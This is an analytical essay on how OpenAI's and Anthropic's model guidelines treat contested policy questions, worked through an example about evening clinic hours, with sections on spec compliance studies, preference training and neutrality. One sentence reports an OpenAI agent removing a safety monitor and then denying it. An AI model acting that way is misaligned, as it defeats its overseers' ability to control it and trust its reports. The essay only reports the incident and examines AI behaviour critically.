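OpenAI's 2025 edition includes an easy question with a strict "yes or no" format. The user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the approved answer is "Yes". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 edition also have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

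A closer example is a voter who insists that the model pick a side in a debate. The approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. This is honest about the lack of a reason, at least when the coin flip is mentioned along with the answer. If the voter repeats only the "yes" to a neighbour, it sounds like an AI system's verdict. The model would do better to tell the voter at what point the answer would change.

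The official has already told the model that the region values each day cut from the wait at £1 per visit. At that value, the answer is yes for any plausible fall in waits. A one-word answer is defensible here because the person responsible has supplied the weight and the uncertainty can't change the result.

Most officials will be vaguer. They might say that "access comes first" without saying whether a day is worth 40p or 80p, and the verdict depends on which. In a passage of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again, and to raise these points where appropriate. But the model should not treat its prediction of what users would decide as a decision they have made. So it could tell the official that the evening hours make sense if a day is worth more than 50p and ask whether "first"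 means at least that much, but it shouldn't privately assume 80p and answer yes.

Stored conversations make this harder. The 2026 edition adds a subsection on using context such as earlier chats and memories. If the official gave the £1 figure last spring while discussing emergency care, it may not apply to routine appointments. A model that uses the figure should mention it so that the official can correct it.

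A consultancy that builds an advice tool might instruct the model to always finish with a recommendation. Anthropic tells Claude to follow such instructions from businesses, which it calls operators, if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, as a new employee would. OpenAI likewise ranks developers' instructions above users'. But when indicators move in opposite directions, an instruction to recommend doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. The model can ask for the weights, or choose them and state its choice.

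Suppose a company that sells evening scheduling software tells the model to recommend evening opening to everyone, so that the company has chosen the model's conclusion. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to a user who asks its opinion begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It relies partly on its usage policies, which prohibit some forms of deception. It is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that stop users forming informed opinions.

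Anthropic tells Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. For a region that values a day at 20p, evening opening costs £3 per visit and provides £1.20 of benefit, a loss of £1.80. Over 500,000 visits a year, the harm is £900,000 of public money. Whether this is enough for Claude to disregard the instruction is a matter of judgement. A milder option is to make the company's case and still report the £3.

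| Who asks | Who supplied the weight | A reply that seems to fit both documents |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Nobody | "Yes if a day off the wait is worth more than 50p a visit to you, and no if it is worth less. Waits fell by six days and each visit costs £3 more." |
| Official who values a day at £1 | The official | "Yes. At £1 a day, the shorter wait is worth £6 a visit and costs £3." |
| User of the consultancy's tool | The consultancy | "Keep the evening hours. This assumes that a day off the wait is worth £1 a visit, and below 50p the advice would be to end them." |

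### Whether the models follow the documents

A published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. When OpenAI released the new edition of its rulebook, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

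*SpecEval* (2025) systematically checks whether 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published rules. The researchers generated prompts to test each of more than 100 rules and had each developer's own models judge the answers. They reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's models are the judge. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

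That figure could be too high or too low for ordinary use. Prompts written to probe a rule are probably harder than everyday questions, which would make the models look worse than they are. But a judge from the same developer may miss the same errors as the model and pass answers that an outside judge would fail. The models are also more than a year old. OpenAI has since built its own tests of how well models follow the Spec, which it announced in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

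It would be easier to test whether a model respects a user's priorities on a mixed result than to test most of these rules, because the right answers follow from arithmetic. A tester could describe the clinics ten times, raising the stated value of a day by 10p each time from 10p to £1. The model should answer no up to 40p, say the clinics are level at 50p, and answer yes from 60p. A model that answered yes every time would be using its own weight instead of the user's. There is some reason to expect errors between these two patterns, since the Claude models that Yamin and colleagues tested only partly followed stated weights.

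### What training on forced choices leaves out

*AI Agents and Hard Choices*, by Wang, raises a doubt about models that learn from human preferences, and better instructions might not remove it. Developers commonly train models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and a rater who must choose one can't record that neither is better.

The usual way to learn from such choices is to give every option a score *r* and assume that

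P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where P is the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores mean an even split. Like a weighted sum, the formula leaves no room for incomparability.

The small-improvement test from the clinics makes the trouble visible. Suppose raters compare three arrangements: the old daytime hours, evening opening at an extra £3 a visit, and evening opening at an extra £2.90. Nearly everyone prefers paying £2.90 to paying £3. But the raters find the old hours and the evening hours hard to compare, so they split evenly at either price. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

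| Comparison | Raters choosing the first | Predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evening at £2.90 or evening at £3 | 95% | 79% |
| Evening at £2.90 or the old hours | 50% | 66% |
| The old hours or evening at £3 | 50% | 66% |

No set of scores can reproduce all three rows. The even splits in the second and third rows would require all three arrangements to have the same score, which would imply that raters are indifferent to the 10p. The best fit ranks the old hours between the two evening options. It predicts a two-to-one preference where the raters had none, and it makes a 10p difference look decisive.

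The same data could also arise if half the raters firmly value a day at more than 50p and the other half at less than 48p. No individual would then find the choice hard, but the percentages would be the same. Pooled choices can't distinguish one person who is torn from two people who disagree. An advisor should treat those cases differently, because a torn person may need help thinking, while two people who disagree need a fair way to decide.

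One reply to Wang is that a language model doesn't have to choose between the clinics, because it can write "neither arrangement is better." In training, people score whole answers, so raters can reward that one if they find it more accurate than a confident yes. The formula then ranks two pieces of text, which may well be comparable even when the policies they describe are not. This reply seems correct but incomplete.

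Wang still worries that a model may say "neither is better" in the wrong cases. If raters prefer decisive answers, training will discourage the phrase even where it is true, and if they prefer modest ones, the model may learn to use it everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that rewording the same odds could change whether a model answered "uncertain," so a model's expressions of doubt don't always reflect the choice it faces.

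The clinics example could also test this, using the earlier range of reasonable values for a day. If a model calls the choice hard at an extra cost of £3 but switches to "yes" at £2.90, it was treating the two arrangements as tied. If it still calls the choice hard at £2.10, where every reasonable value favours evening opening, it is using the phrase to avoid answering.

The reply also fails when the user permits only "yes" or "no". The model must then pick one, as the raters did, and the user can't tell whether it considered the answer or just picked it. An AI agent that sets the clinics' hours itself must also choose whether to open them, whatever it writes about the difficulty.

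### Neutrality and help

OpenAI's case for neutrality is partly about its own power. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same argument applies to verdicts on policy. Suppose a hundred regions ask the same model about evening clinics, and the values they place on a day are spread evenly between nothing and £1. About half of them should drop the evening hours. A model with a built-in value of 60p would advise all hundred to keep them, misleading far more regions than a human consultant with the same bias would. None of the regions would know that the others had received the same advice for the same reason.

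Neutrality has drawbacks, though. OpenAI concedes that its rule may be controversial, because a model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider plainly wrong. Deciding which questions are open and which have a clear answer also involves values. And if neutrality makes an answer evasive, that can be worse than an opinionated answer for someone who knows how to discount the opinion and has little time, such as a voter with ten minutes before the polls close or an adviser with a meeting in two hours.

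A conditional verdict resolves much of this conflict, since it gives the user an answer and leaves the choice to them. The conflict remains when the user has no idea what a day's wait is worth and wants advice on that. If the model suggests a figure, it shapes the user's values, but if it declines, it withholds the help they asked for. It could describe what other regions have paid to shorten waits, but its choice of regions would also influence the user.

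*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring neutrality by "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, considers "objectivity" too incoherent to be useful. Accuracy isn't enough, because true facts can deceive people, as the one-sided summaries of search results did. Training a model to have no effect on beliefs would be even worse, since the model would lie to stop people from changing their minds.

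These invented figures show how the rule would judge four replies about the clinics:

| Reply | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it worked" | 90% | 20% |
| A refusal without a reason | 40% | 40% |
| The two figures alone | 70% | 70% |
| A conditional verdict | 82% | 78% |

The rule rules out the plain "yes", which pleases only one side, and ranks the two figures above the refusal, although both are equally even-handed. This makes it better than any definition that rewards a model for not answering. But if the percentages must match exactly, the two figures also rank above the conditional verdict, which both sides consider fairer. Comparing replies by the percentage from the less satisfied side, and choosing the highest, would avoid this problem and select the conditional verdict, at 78%.

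Both sides can also approve of a reply that has a fault neither of them notices. If the evening shifts were causing nurses to leave the clinics, but both sides cared only about wait times and costs, they might both call a reply fair even if it never mentioned the nurses.
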